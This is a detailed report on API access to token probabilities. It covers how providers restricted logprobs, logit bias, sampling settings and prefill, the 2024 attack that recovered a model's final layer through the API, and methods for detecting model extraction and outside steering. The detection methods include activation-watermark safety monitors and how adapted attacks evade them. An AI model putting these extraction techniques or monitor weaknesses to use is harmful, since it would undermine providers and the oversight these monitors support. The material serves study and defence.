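Users reported inconsistent logprobs support in the previous generation of models, which is a reason for caution. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reported that requests for logprobs on GPT-5.2 had begun to fail with a server error. In another user's tests, the API returned up to five alternatives for each token on GPT-5.1. On GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4, it returned the logprob of the token the model had written, but failed when the user requested two or more alternatives. A later post reported success with 20 alternatives on GPT-5.4 and the same error on GPT-5.4 mini.

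This looks more like a fault than a policy. When OpenAI blocks logprobs on purpose, the API returns a specific message, which one user quoted from other GPT-5 models: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models."

The partial failure affects the methods differently. Proxy-tuning needs the alternatives because it works by raising one of them above the model's first choice. Users could still learn a fixed bias, which requires only the logprob of the token written. Users in the thread got the most reliable results from GPT-5.1, but OpenAI plans to shut it down on April 1, 2027 and recommends GPT-6 Sol as the replacement.

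### Logit bias

Logit bias, which Carlini and colleagues used in their 2024 model-stealing experiments, is a separate setting from logprobs, so an API can accept it while refusing logprobs. OpenAI's general API reference still describes logit bias, but support varies by model. The GPT-6 guide and the changelog entries for GPT-6 and its successors don't mention it. It may be missing from the list of settings to remove because it still works, or because OpenAI assumed nobody would send it.

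For the previous generation, a user in another forum thread, *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, tried the settings of gpt-5-chat-latest one by one and found that the API accepted logit bias but refused logprobs. The thread also includes sample code that bans the tokens for a code-block marker and the word "json". According to a comment in the code, the bias works only if temperature is 0 or 1 and top_p is 1. If so, the API could accept a request and silently ignore the bias, and a customer would have to check the output to see whether it was applied.

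With that combination, the bank could set a bias for "clients" by hand but could not learn biases from the model's own answers.

Logit bias could also replace logprobs in a token-by-token loop. The program would send the small models' offsets as biases, and the API would apply them and pick the token. But the API would still have to continue a draft, and the offsets would have to fit within its limit on the number of biased tokens.

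### When Anthropic removed sampling settings and prefill

Anthropic's restrictions are easier to date because the company dates each change to its API. On January 15, 2025, it was still extending prefill, allowing it in requests that also use tools. The table follows Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) from the first restriction onwards. Its third setting, top_k, limits sampling to the k most likely tokens.

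| Date | Model or software | Change |
|---|---|---|
| August 5, 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Accepts temperature or top_p, but not both |
| February 5, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Rejects prefill |
| April 16, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Rejects any non-default temperature, top_p or top_k |
| June 9, 2026 | Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5 | Reject prefill; reasoning is always on |
| June 30, 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Rejects non-default sampling settings |
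| August 20, 2026 | Python library, version 1.0 | Drops the three sampling settings and the old Text Completions API |
| October 7, 2026 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Can reject sampling settings and prefill |

Anthropic mentions only "breaking changes" in the April entry. It named the sampling settings on May 28, when it released Opus 4.8 and said that the new model rejected them, as Opus 4.7 did. It doesn't announce the return of either feature in the entries for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5.

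Anthropic restricted its most expensive models first and its cheapest, Haiku, eight months after Opus 4.6. Some older models are still less restricted. In its notes on Haiku 5.5, Anthropic warns that code written for Haiku 4.5 may break because of sampling settings and prefill, which implies that Haiku 4.5 accepts both. Sonnet 4.6 apparently still accepts sampling settings, since a note dated November 3, 2026 describes what happens to requests that use them.

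This access is temporary because Anthropic regularly retires old models. It shut down Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 in June 2026 and Opus 4.1 in August, and it has scheduled Sonnet 4.5's shutdown for November 30. The release notes up to November 9 list no shutdown date for Haiku 4.5.

Logprobs and logit bias don't appear in the same notes from October 2024 onwards. A third party that wants to steer Claude token by token would therefore need features that Anthropic hasn't announced for any model in that time.

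#### What the restrictions change in practice

Losing the temperature setting does little to stop best-of-n selection, because Anthropic's API defaults to a temperature of 1 and the answers still vary. The bank can no longer use the setting to get more variety when 16 letters come out nearly alike, but it could still vary the wording of its prompt.

Losing prefill matters more, because selecting text piece by piece depends on it. A program can paste the draft into the prompt instead, but it then has to check each time that the model hasn't rewritten the draft. This seems manageable for a four-paragraph letter but harder with 30-token pieces, which often end mid-sentence.

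Developers who used prefill to get structured data can now use structured outputs instead, which Anthropic has offered as a regular feature since January 29, 2026. The caller supplies a format, and the API guarantees that the answer matches it. OpenAI's GPT-6 models have a similar feature. If the bank needed every letter to contain a date, a reference number and a body, structured outputs would help, but they wouldn't make the body sound like the bank.

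### More control over instructions

While both companies were restricting the choice of tokens, they added ways to change the model's instructions during a task. Since May 28, 2026, developers can insert a system message, which carries their instructions, mid-conversation with Claude Opus 4.8. OpenAI lets callers send a correction while GPT-6 is still working and calls this "mid-turn steering". Anthropic also uses the word, describing its effort setting as the main control for "steering" Opus 5.

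These features count as input control here because the model still chooses every token by its own probabilities. They suit methods in which a small trained model writes advice for the large one. The bank's advisor could read each customer's letter and add two or three sentences of guidance as a system message. Placing the guidance after the existing conversation keeps the cached part intact. It also avoids editing earlier turns, which matters because newer Claude models tie their reasoning to those turns.

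Selection has also become cheap. At autumn 2026 prices, a 400-token letter from a 500-token prompt costs about 1 cent on Opus 5.5 and 0.025 cents on GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI's cheapest GPT-6 model, if neither model reasons first. Best-of-16 would cost 16 cents on Opus 5.5 and 0.4 cents on Luna, which is less than half the price of one letter from Opus 5.5.

A third party pays less if it can wait for results. Anthropic charges half price for batches on Opus 5.5, and since November 17, 2026, OpenAI has offered discounts on Luna and several other models of 30% for completion within two hours and 40% for completion within eight. The bank does not need its letters within seconds, so best-of-16 on a cheap model may be better value than a single answer from an expensive one, depending on how often the cheap model writes an acceptable letter.

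### Google and the hosts of open models

Dong's 2025 guide shows that Google was encouraging developers to use logprobs with Gemini at the time. Users have since reported that logprobs no longer work on Gemini 3 models. User reports alone can't establish whether Google withdrew the feature or a fault broke it. In the GPT-5.2 thread, for example, a feature that seemed to one user to have been withdrawn worked for another.

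Every method described so far works on an open model that a third party runs itself, on its own or a rented machine. The third party can also fine-tune the model directly, so outside steering makes sense mainly when the model is too large to train or when several customers need different versions.

Many developers instead buy access to an open model from a company that hosts it. The model's weights are already public, so the host has less reason to hide probabilities. These hosts often give customers more control, but each decides which settings to offer, so a developer can't infer them from the model's licence.

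### Methods and the access they need

The table covers the GPT-6 family up to GPT-6.1, current Claude models, Gemini 3 and hosted open models. "Unconfirmed" means that the provider's documentation doesn't settle the point, even if users have reported a result. For GPT-6.2, all but the last two rows are unconfirmed.

| Method | Access needed | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Hosts of open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
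| Basic proxy-tuning, CPT, Plugin | A score for every token in the vocabulary | No; at most 20 logprobs | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Proxy-tuning of a one-token answer | A few logprobs | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra with reasoning off (implied) | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed; users report failures | Unconfirmed |
| Proxy-tuning of a longer answer | A few logprobs or logit bias, and continuation of a draft | Unconfirmed | Not on models that reject prefill | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
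| Learning a fixed bias | The logprob of each token written | Same three models (implied) | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed; users report failures | Unconfirmed |
| Applying a fixed bias | Logit bias | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Selection in pieces | Continuation of a draft | Unconfirmed | Haiku 4.5 (implied); not Opus 4.6 or Fable 5 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Best-of-n selection | Finished text | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
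| Advice from a small model | A prompt and finished text | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

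## Why did providers withdraw probabilities, and what is lost?

Providers rarely explain why an API setting disappears. The best-documented case is from March 2024, when OpenAI changed how logprobs and logit bias work together. Researchers had combined the two to copy a small part of OpenAI's models, which was possible because of how a model calculates its logits.

### Why logits reveal a model's structure

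The last step of that calculation is a multiplication. After processing the text so far, the model holds a list of numbers called the hidden vector, h, and multiplies it by a fixed matrix, W, with one row for each token:

logits = W × h

The hidden vector is much shorter than the vocabulary. In LLaMA 7B it has 4,096 numbers, while the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens.

Suppose the bank's model has a vocabulary of five tokens and a hidden vector of two numbers. The table shows W and the logits for three prompts, whose hidden vectors are (1, 1), (1, −1) and (1, 3). For example, the logit of "clients" for prompt C is 1 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 4.

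| Token | W, column 1 | W, column 2 | Prompt A | Prompt B | Prompt C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| customers | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| clients | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| patrons | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −3 |
| guests | −1 | 1 | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| friends | −2 | −1 | −3 | −1 | −5 |

An outsider who sees only the last three columns can discover that C is twice A minus B in every row. The logits for any other prompt are also a mixture of A and B, because a hidden vector of two numbers allows only two independent directions. The outsider can find the size of the hidden vector by collecting outputs until every new one is a mixture of earlier ones.

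The same pattern lets the outsider fill in missing values. If they know A and B but only the first two logits for C, they can use those two logits to work out the mixture and then calculate the other three.

The outsider can also recover W, but only up to multiplication by an unknown square matrix, because changes such as doubling W and halving every hidden vector leave the logits the same. Returning logprobs instead of logits doesn't hide the pattern, because the two differ only by a constant within each list, and subtracting the list's average removes it.

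### A layer for under $20

A real API returned scores for only a few tokens, but a logit bias could bring other tokens onto the list. Carlini and colleagues used this to recover the final matrix of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for about $4 and $12 respectively. The models' hidden vectors had 1,024 and 2,048 numbers. The recovered weights were typically off by less than 0.001 once the researchers had allowed for the unknown square matrix.

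They had OpenAI's permission for these tests. For two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo they recovered only the size of the hidden vector, which OpenAI confirmed but asked them not to publish. They estimated that recovering the full matrix would have cost up to $2,000 for one version and $8,000 for the other.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently found the same weakness in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They collected nearly 6,000 full outputs from GPT-3.5 Turbo and found between 4,600 and 4,650 independent directions. Developers usually make the hidden vector's size a power of two or a sum of such powers, so they considered 4,096 and 4,608. They thought 4,096 more likely, although 4,608 fits the measurement and 4,096 would require about 500 of the outputs to have been faulty. They also guessed that the model had about 7 billion weights, assuming an ordinary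 design. A mixture-of-experts model, for example, would have many more weights for a hidden vector of the same size.

The final matrix is a small part of a model. In LLaMA 7B, it holds about 131 million weights (32,000 × 4,096), or 2% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences and no obvious way to reach the next layer, because the calculations before the final multiplication are nonlinear. Finlayson and colleagues thought the worst effect might be that full outputs became about 25 times cheaper to obtain from GPT-3.5.

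Basic proxy-tuning also needs full outputs, but even the cheaper method would have been useless for steering. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that it takes at least 1,000 API calls for each output, so a 400-token letter would need at least 400,000 calls.

### What OpenAI changed in March 2024

In a post about their paper, Carlini and colleagues write that they notified the vulnerable providers in December 2023. Google changed its API after the usual 90 days, and OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024.

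OpenAI kept both settings but separated them. In *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reported that a bias still affected which token the model chose but no longer changed the returned logprobs. Finlayson and colleagues describe the same change. In the bank's original three-token example, a bias of 1.0 on "clients" would have raised its reported logprob from −1.41 to −0.76 before the change, but after March 2024 the API would still report −1.41.

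The change also affected people who had no interest in the model's structure. The same user had been setting large biases so that the list of logprobs would contain only certain tokens, and asked for another way to do this. The GPT-3.5 news trial, for example, needed scores for A, B, C and D. Before the change, a bias could have added any letter missing from the list.

However, a user in a second thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, noticed that callers could now get 20 logprobs per position, up from five. So OpenAI closed this route without withdrawing probabilities in general, and it still offered them with the GPT-4.1 models in 2025. Its refusal to return logprobs for reasoning models is a separate decision that the 2024 episode doesn't explain.

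### How the defences compare

The two papers discuss several ways to protect the final layer.

| Defence | Effect on recovering the layer | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Remove logit bias | Stops all methods known in 2024 | Customers can't raise or lower chosen tokens |
| Allow only a list of banned tokens | Stops the attack by Carlini and colleagues | Customers can't make a token more likely |
| Remove logprobs but keep logit bias | Makes it more expensive | Customers lose confidence scores and some steering methods |
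| Forbid the two settings in one request | Makes it about ten times as expensive | Customers can't look up the score of a chosen token |
| Add noise to the logits | Makes the recovered matrix less accurate | The model's output gets worse |
| Limit biased requests for each prompt | Can stop it if one person can't use many accounts | The provider must keep and compare users' requests |
| Change the model's final layers | Can hide or remove the pattern | The provider pays for more computation or a new model |

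Removing logit bias is the simplest complete defence, and Carlini and colleagues point out that Anthropic's API was never vulnerable because it had never offered the setting. But removing it also prevents legitimate uses, which their paper says include constrained output and proxy-tuning.

Separating the two settings is a reasonable compromise if the provider mainly wants to make extraction expensive. Finlayson and colleagues object that the extra cost may not last, because their method needs far fewer calls per output once an outsider has learned the model's structure.

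Noise is harder to judge because, although enough of it would certainly hide the pattern, Carlini and colleagues describe their experiments as preliminary. They also found that storing LLaMA 7B's weights at lower precision did not hide the pattern, even at 4 bits per weight, presumably because a coarser W still multiplies a short hidden vector.

In one of the design changes, the provider adds extra columns to W as a decoy and fills the matching part of the hidden vector with random numbers, too small to affect the text noticeably. Carlini and colleagues used this to make GPT-2 Small's hidden vector appear to have 1,024 numbers instead of 768. The decoy conceals the model's size without changing the API, so of all these defences it would inconvenience customers the least.

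### Stated and inferred motives

Protecting the final layer is the only well-documented motive, and even that account comes mainly from the researchers, who say that OpenAI and Google acted in response to their work. OpenAI gave more general reasons for secrecy in its GPT-4 technical report, which Carlini and colleagues quote. It cited "the competitive landscape" and the safety implications of large models as reasons to withhold the model's size and design. OpenAI gives no reason in its error message about logprobs on reasoning models.

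Observers have to infer the other motives. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that providers don't return full outputs because they are large and expensive to send. At two bytes per score, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would add 200 kilobytes to every token and 80 megabytes to a 400-token letter. But cost can't explain why a provider would withhold a list of only 20 scores.

A more plausible reason for that is to make the product simpler. Providers have to make each setting work on each new model, and the faults users reported with GPT-5.2 suggest this takes some effort. Providers may also have safety reasons to restrict steering, because it can weaken a model's refusals as well as strengthen them.

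#### Reasoning models

Logprobs are less informative when a model reasons in hidden text before it answers. Suppose a model's reasoning on a multiple-choice question leads to C in 60% of attempts and to B in 40%, and the model then writes the resulting letter with probability 0.99. Whichever letter the customer receives, its logprob is about −0.01, which looks like near certainty. The logprob measures only how reliably the model repeats the conclusion of its reasoning, so a provider might reasonably decide that it would mislead people.

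The logprobs might also reveal something about the hidden reasoning, which, like a hidden prompt, comes before the answer and influences its probabilities. In 2023 Morris and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct hidden prompts from output probabilities, and Finlayson and colleagues proposed a way to improve the method. Any link between this concern and the providers' decisions is speculation.

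#### Copying a model through its outputs

Providers may also worry about distillation, in which someone trains a new model to imitate an existing one. Probabilities seem useful for this because they also show what the model nearly wrote. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests how much probabilities help.

The "teacher" was Qwen3-0.6B after further training on GSM8K, which raised its test accuracy from 4.0% to 44.6%. Each "student" started as the same model without that training. Two students learned only from the teacher's scores on the text of the problems, and a third learned from 2,000 of its written solutions. The last column shows how much of the teacher's 40.6-point gain each student acquired.

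| What the student learned from | Score on GSM8K | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of the likeliest tokens | 8.8% | 12% |
| Scores of the whole vocabulary | 26.9% | 56% |
| Written solutions | 43.0% | 96% |
| Written solutions and scores | 45.7% | 103% |

A student trained on a short list of the teacher's scores did hardly better than one trained only on general text, which scored 7.4%. Written solutions gave the student nearly all of the gain, and the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. In a repeat of the test with a programming task, the student got about 45% of the gain from scores and all of it from written programs.

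Withholding logprobs therefore seems to do little to prevent copying as long as the provider still sells the text. Hiding the model's reasoning probably does more, because the best students learned from written reasoning. But the experiment made copying easy, since the teacher and student were small and began with the same weights. Nie and colleagues describe it as something like an upper limit, and logprobs might matter more when the student is a different kind of model.

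### What customers and researchers lose

Withdrawing probabilities removes a way to adapt a model without handing over private data. Hiranandani and colleagues argue that many companies don't want to give a provider their data for fine-tuning, and that logits would let them train a small model of their own instead.

Plugin only partly protects the bank's data, because its training needs the large model's probabilities for every example. If the large model is hosted, the provider receives the text of every example, although it doesn't get the labelled training set or the finished small model. Proxy-tuning protects the data better, because the bank can train the expert entirely on its own computers. The provider sees only the requests that the bank sends later.

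Plugin would also need the API to report probabilities for text the customer supplies. OpenAI's API once did this, according to Carlini and colleagues, but OpenAI removed the option.

#### Confidence

A customer who sends doubtful cases to a human needs a measure of doubt. Ideally the measure is calibrated, so that answers given a probability of 80% are right 80% of the time. Logprobs may not be calibrated, but the customer can correct them using past results.

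A logprob gives the probability of an answer from a single request. Without logprobs, the customer can estimate that probability by asking the same question repeatedly and counting the answers. If the model answers "yes" 80% of the time, the estimate has a standard error of 8 percentage points after 25 repeats and 4 after 100.

For reasoning models, repeating the request may be a better method than reading logprobs. In the example with C and B, repeated requests would show the 60–40 split that was not visible in the logprob. The loss is therefore greatest for models that answer without reasoning first, and some current OpenAI models apparently still return logprobs in that mode.

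#### Research

Researchers also use probabilities to study hosted models. For instance, *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) measures the risk that people can extract a model's training data through an API, both for APIs that return up to 20 probabilities and for those that return only text.

With full outputs, researchers could also identify the model behind an API, because the matrix W differs between models and so does the set of logits each can produce. Finlayson and colleagues showed that an output from one version of a small open model didn't fit versions saved shortly before or after it in training. A provider who suspected a competitor of serving a stolen model could run the same check, but a little further training would disguise the copy.

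#### Noticing silent changes

A provider can alter a model without changing its name, sometimes without knowing it. In 2025, infrastructure faults at Anthropic affected up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and went unnoticed for weeks (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*).

Logprobs make such changes cheap to detect. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) sent the single letter "x" as a prompt and requested one token with its logprobs. The values vary slightly between identical requests, so the test compares averages from two periods. It then shuffles the results between the periods many times to see how often chance alone produces a difference that large.

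The test was tried on 290 altered versions of five open models. It could detect a single step of fine-tuning, though every method tested had difficulty with small LoRA updates. Hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two methods that read only text. The test was also more accurate than both, but its lead over the more expensive one was within the margin of error. In over four months of hourly checks on commercial APIs, it found signs of nine changes across 14 models hosted by Fireworks.

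But only 23% of the endpoints reachable through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers, returned logprobs, so the 2026 method uses only the output text. It finds prompts where the two most likely tokens have almost equal logits, then requests one token at a temperature near zero. If the two logits are equal, each token appears about half the time. At a temperature of 0.001, raising one logit by only 0.01 makes that token about 22,000 times as likely as the other, so it appears almost every time. At a temperature of 1, the same change would shift the odds by 1%.

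Chauvin and colleagues tested 131 endpoints, easily found suitable prompts for most of them, and report about the same accuracy as with logprobs. Their method seems to replace much of what monitors lost, but it depends on a low temperature, which callers can't set on GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 4.7. For those models, the removal of sampling settings may therefore hinder outside monitoring more than the lack of logprobs does.

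Text alone also reveals less about what a provider changed. Finlayson and colleagues point out that a new hidden prompt changes a model's logits but not the set of logits it can produce, whereas retraining the whole model changes both. Someone with full outputs could therefore tell the two apart.

### Would partial access be enough?

A provider can offer partial access to the logits. None of the studies here tests such a compromise directly, but their results give some idea of what different compromises would preserve.

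A list of the 20 most likely tokens covers most of the probability. For the small mathematics model that Nie and colleagues studied, the tokens outside the list held 17.6% of it on average. Proxy-tuning could work within such a list most of the time, but it would miss a token that the small models strongly favour and the large model ranks 21st.

The provider could also round the logprobs. With rounding to one decimal place, the difference between two tokens would be off by at most 0.1, which changes their odds by about 10%. That hardly matters for steering, since the proxy-tuning offsets in the bank's letter changed the odds of "clients" against "customers" by a factor of 12. Confidence scores would also remain usable. Rounding would hurt monitoring more, because a single step of fine-tuning might change the values too little to show after rounding. Averaging many requests could recover some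 of the lost detail, since the values vary between requests.

It is less clear how much protection rounding the outputs would give. Unlike storing the weights at lower precision, rounding changes the outputs directly, so the output for prompt C would no longer be an exact mixture of those for A and B. Someone would have to test how coarse the rounding must be to hide the final layer. Rounding wouldn't stop anyone from using the model's text to copy it.

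Providers could also give full access only to approved users. Carlini and colleagues did something similar when they got permission for their tests and had OpenAI check the results. Approval would suit research and large customers with a contract, but it would work poorly for monitoring, because the provider would know which requests came from the monitors and could keep serving them the old model while everyone else received the new one. Ordinary customers would also have to rely on the monitors' reports instead of checking for themselves.

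Finally, the provider could do the calculation itself, as it already does with logit bias. In principle, the bank could upload a small expert and anti-expert, and the provider could apply their offsets at every token. The bank would then no longer need to run the token-by-token loop, which would make proxy-tuning whole letters practical. For yes-or-no questions, the provider could return only the probabilities of the two permitted answers.

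The bank would lose some of the privacy that made outside adaptation attractive. The provider would now hold a copy of a model trained on the bank's letters, and that model may reproduce parts of them. The provider would also know exactly how the bank was steering the output.

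## Can a provider recognise outside steering in its traffic?

When the bank runs its expert and anti-expert itself, the provider sees only who sent each request and when, its text and settings, and the answer returned. It has to infer any steering from those.

No published detector appears to have been built for decoding-time steering. In *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) call monitoring deployed systems largely underexplored. Their list of fourteen threats includes copying a model through its API, but not a customer choosing among the model's outputs.

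### The trace each method should leave

No study seems to have measured what steering looks like in API traffic, so the middle column of this table is inferred from how each method works.

| Method | What the provider would probably see | Ordinary uses that look similar |
|---|---|---|
| Token-by-token loop | Hundreds of one-token requests, each repeating the last with one more token of the draft | Autocomplete in a text editor |
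| Proxy-tuning of a one-token answer | One token and its logprobs in every request | Classification with a confidence score, multiple-choice tests |
| Bias recalculated at each step | New biases at every call, with a growing draft | A program that forces output into a fixed format |
| Applying a fixed bias | The same list of biases in every request | Banning a word or a code-block marker |
| Learning a fixed bias | Dozens of answers to each of thousands of prompts, with logprobs | Evaluation, production of training data |
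| Best-of-n selection | Many copies of one prompt | Retries, majority voting, evaluation |
| Selection in pieces | Several continuations of a draft, then requests that extend one of them | Writing tools that let a person pick a continuation |
| Advice from a small model | An instruction that changes with every request | Prompts that software assembles from customer records |

The token-by-token loop should be the easiest to recognise. For the bank's 400-token letter, it sends about 700 input tokens for every output token, while an ordinary request sends 1.25. Almost all of the loop's input is repeated, which distinguishes it from classifying long documents, where the ratio can be the same but the input is new each time. Providers that charge less for repeated input already have to recognise the repetition.

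The provider can also compare the token that the outside program picked, which each request contains, with the token it returned one call earlier. Going by the Llama 2 experiments, proxy-tuning would change the most likely token at 54 to 98 places in the bank's letter. A person editing a draft also causes mismatches, but does not make several edits a second.

One-token requests alone are weak evidence of steering. Chauvin and colleagues, for example, use them to check whether a provider has silently changed a model. They found that in September 2025 OpenAI began to require at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter, though not on its own API. Such a minimum affects people who monitor models for changes or use them for classification, as well as anyone who is steering.

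A request that uses logit bias contains the steering rule. People who set biases by hand probably choose a few tokens and extreme values such as −100, while a learned bias covers many tokens with fractional values. A list of 300 decimals would suggest that a program calculated it. The provider can turn the token numbers back into words and see, for example, that the list favours the word "clients", but some entries may mean nothing, like the number 453 in the bias that Cohen and colleagues learned.

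Changing biases can also be a sign of the 2024 attack on the final layer. A provider should be able to tell the attack from steering, because the attack varies the biases while the prompt stays the same, whereas a steering program sends a longer draft each time.

Best-of-n selection leaves a much weaker trace. If the bank requests 16 versions of a letter, the provider sees 16 ordinary requests with ordinary answers. Researchers also sample each question several times to get an average score, as Zhang and colleagues did in their reasoning experiments, and customers without logprobs may repeat a question to estimate the model's confidence. If the bank submits its requests as a discounted batch, the provider can't learn anything from their timing either.

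Some steering leaves the provider almost nothing to detect. Training a proxy-tuning expert requires no calls to the hosted model, though Xie and colleagues used 31 to train theirs for Qwen-Plus. A program that replaces words in a finished answer never contacts the provider.

### Detecting attempts to copy a model

The nearest evidence comes from research on detecting model extraction, which includes distillation. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, June 2026) proposes a detector that needs no examples of attacks, only past queries that the provider believes to be harmless.

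A small language model turns each query into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. The detector then compares a batch of 1,500 new queries with batches of harmless ones:

score = similarity within the new batch + similarity within the harmless batch − 2 × similarity between the two

Each term in this score, called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is an average over pairs of queries. If all three averages are 0.30, the score is 0.30 + 0.30 − 0.60 = 0. If the new batch consists of closely related medical questions, its internal average might be 0.50 and the average between the batches 0.25, which gives 0.50 + 0.30 − 0.50 = 0.30. The detector compares harmless batches with one another and sets the alarm threshold at the score that 95% of those comparisons stay below.

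The test used 14 pairs of attack and normal queries and six older methods, which Liu, Guo and Dong adapted to the same conditions. In the table, the false-positive rate is the percentage of harmless batches that raise an alarm, and the other columns show the percentage of batches the detector caught when a given share of their queries were attacks.

| Detector | False positives | 5% attack | 10% attack | 25% attack | All attack |
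|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3 | 59.0 | 93.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 14.2 | 70.5 | 83.2 | 91.9 | 100.0 |
| SEAT | 13.6 | 31.7 | 64.5 | 93.2 | 100.0 |
| DATE | 12.5 | 39.7 | 56.7 | 86.1 | 99.3 |
| Pseudo-class energy | 14.3 | 54.0 | 66.7 | 74.5 | 78.6 |
| CAP | 16.8 | 26.4 | 34.8 | 61.9 | 95.4 |
| PRADA | 7.3 | 18.9 | 25.4 | 58.2 | 77.8 |

The detector depends on large batches and clean reference data. On five of the pairs, when 5% of the queries in a batch were attacks, it caught 74.4% of batches of 1,500 queries but only 1.2% of batches of 100. When attack queries made up 5% of the supposedly harmless reference data, the false-positive rate rose from 1.1% to 62.7%.

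The normal queries came mostly from fixed datasets, which are tidier than real traffic. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) ran the same kind of test on real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of about a million chat messages. The threshold was meant to give false alarms in 1% of weeks, but the test gave them in 11.6%. In 60% of weeks, it detected a simulated campaign of generated mathematics problems spread over 50 accounts.

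Khilar's most robust detector looks for groups of accounts whose topics shift in the same direction. On 17 weeks of data not used to design it, it detected the mathematics campaign every week, with false alarms in 1.9% of cases. But it also raised an alarm every week when ten accounts worked through GSM8K, as an honest customer might when testing a model. The simulated campaign made up 14% to 50% of the accounts observed, far more than a real provider would face. At shares of 2.5% or less, none of Khilar's detectors was both sensitive and reliable.

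#### When honest customers look the same

Khilar gives a simple argument for why better statistics can't solve this. Suppose 5% of honest accounts send requests with exactly the same pattern as best-of-n selection. A detector that flags 1% of all honest accounts can flag at most a fifth of that group, even if it flags nobody else. It can't tell the steering accounts from that group, so it catches at most a fifth of them too. In general,

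detection rate ≤ false-positive rate / share of honest accounts with the same pattern

Khilar states this for weeks of traffic, but the same reasoning applies to accounts. A provider can improve the limit only by finding a feature that separates the two groups. The growing draft might be such a feature for the token-by-token loop, but best-of-n selection has no obvious equivalent.

A provider could use the same calibration method for steering, comparing batches of requests with its own past traffic and setting the threshold without any labelled cases of steering. The detection rates don't apply to steering, because both studies tested detection of unusual topics, and the bank's letters cover the same topics as any other bank's. A detector for steering would have to compare settings, output lengths and repeated prompts, and nobody seems to have tested one.

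### Linking requests across accounts

Stateful monitoring means assessing each request together with earlier ones. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (May 2026), Brown, Bhargav and colleagues applied it to cyberattacks split into harmless-looking tasks for separate accounts.

The monitor first gives each request a suspicion score based on the request's own context. It then embeds the request and assigns it to a cluster of similar requests from any account. When a cluster has collected enough suspicious material from different sessions, the monitor passes the most suspicious items together to a language model, whose output determines whether the new request is refused. About 99% of requests never reach this last step, so they are hardly delayed.

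The researchers hid 50 attack tasks in simulated traffic and repeated the test five times with new background conversations. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests, and counted a harmless conversation as a false positive if the monitor refused any request in it.

| Harmless traffic | Monitor | Attacks caught | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the attack traffic | Single context | 75.0% | 2.72% |
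| 10 times | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 times | Single context | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 times | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Memory helps, but its advantage narrowed as harmless traffic grew, and real abuse is probably much rarer than one conversation in a hundred. Memory can also raise the false-positive rate, as it did in an earlier version that kept ambiguous requests in a cluster's memory too long.

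Linking requests is useful for detecting steering because a single call from a token-by-token loop looks like a classification request, and the growing draft is visible only across the sequence of calls. The two-stage design would also suit a provider with heavy traffic, which could run a low-compute check for repeated prompts on every request and study only a few cases more closely.

The suspicion score measures whether a request looks harmful, so the bank's requests for polite letters would score close to zero however often they arrived. Brown and colleagues' detection rates therefore don't indicate how often a similar monitor would recognise harmless steering.

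### A secret signal inside the model

A provider can also monitor its model's activations, the values computed inside the model, which customers don't see. In *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (March 2026), Aremu, Ognev and colleagues train a model so that its activations point in a secret direction whenever its answer breaks a policy. Unlike a text watermark, this signal never appears in the output.

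The model's internal state at each token is a vector with thousands of dimensions. The provider picks a random vector of the same size as a secret key, then trains the model so that its internal state moves towards the key for prohibited answers and away from it for harmless ones. At each token of a new answer, a monitor measures the cosine similarity between the internal state and the key, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The monitor raises an alarm when the average over the answer exceeds a threshold.

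The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B and compared the watermark with three monitors that have no secret key. All four used thresholds set for a 1% false-positive rate. The third column covers four existing families of attack, and the last covers attacks adapted to a copy or close equivalent of the monitor.

| Monitor | What it reads | Harmful answers missed | Missed after adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
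| LlamaGuard | Text | 64–90% | 85% |
| Qwen3Guard | Text | 39–88% | 79% |
| Activation probe | Internal values | 33–86% | 93% |
| Activation watermark | Internal values | 34–68% | 37% |

The secret key clearly helped against adapted attacks, but the monitor still missed more than a third of the harmful answers. The training also lowered the model's scores on ordinary benchmarks by up to 2.2 percentage points, with the largest drop in programming. Aremu and colleagues didn't test attackers who can query the real detector.

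This monitor would still be useful if a third party used best-of-n selection to steer a model towards prohibited content, because the hosted model writes every candidate answer. In a token-by-token loop, each response is a single token, so the monitor would also have to read the draft sent with the request.
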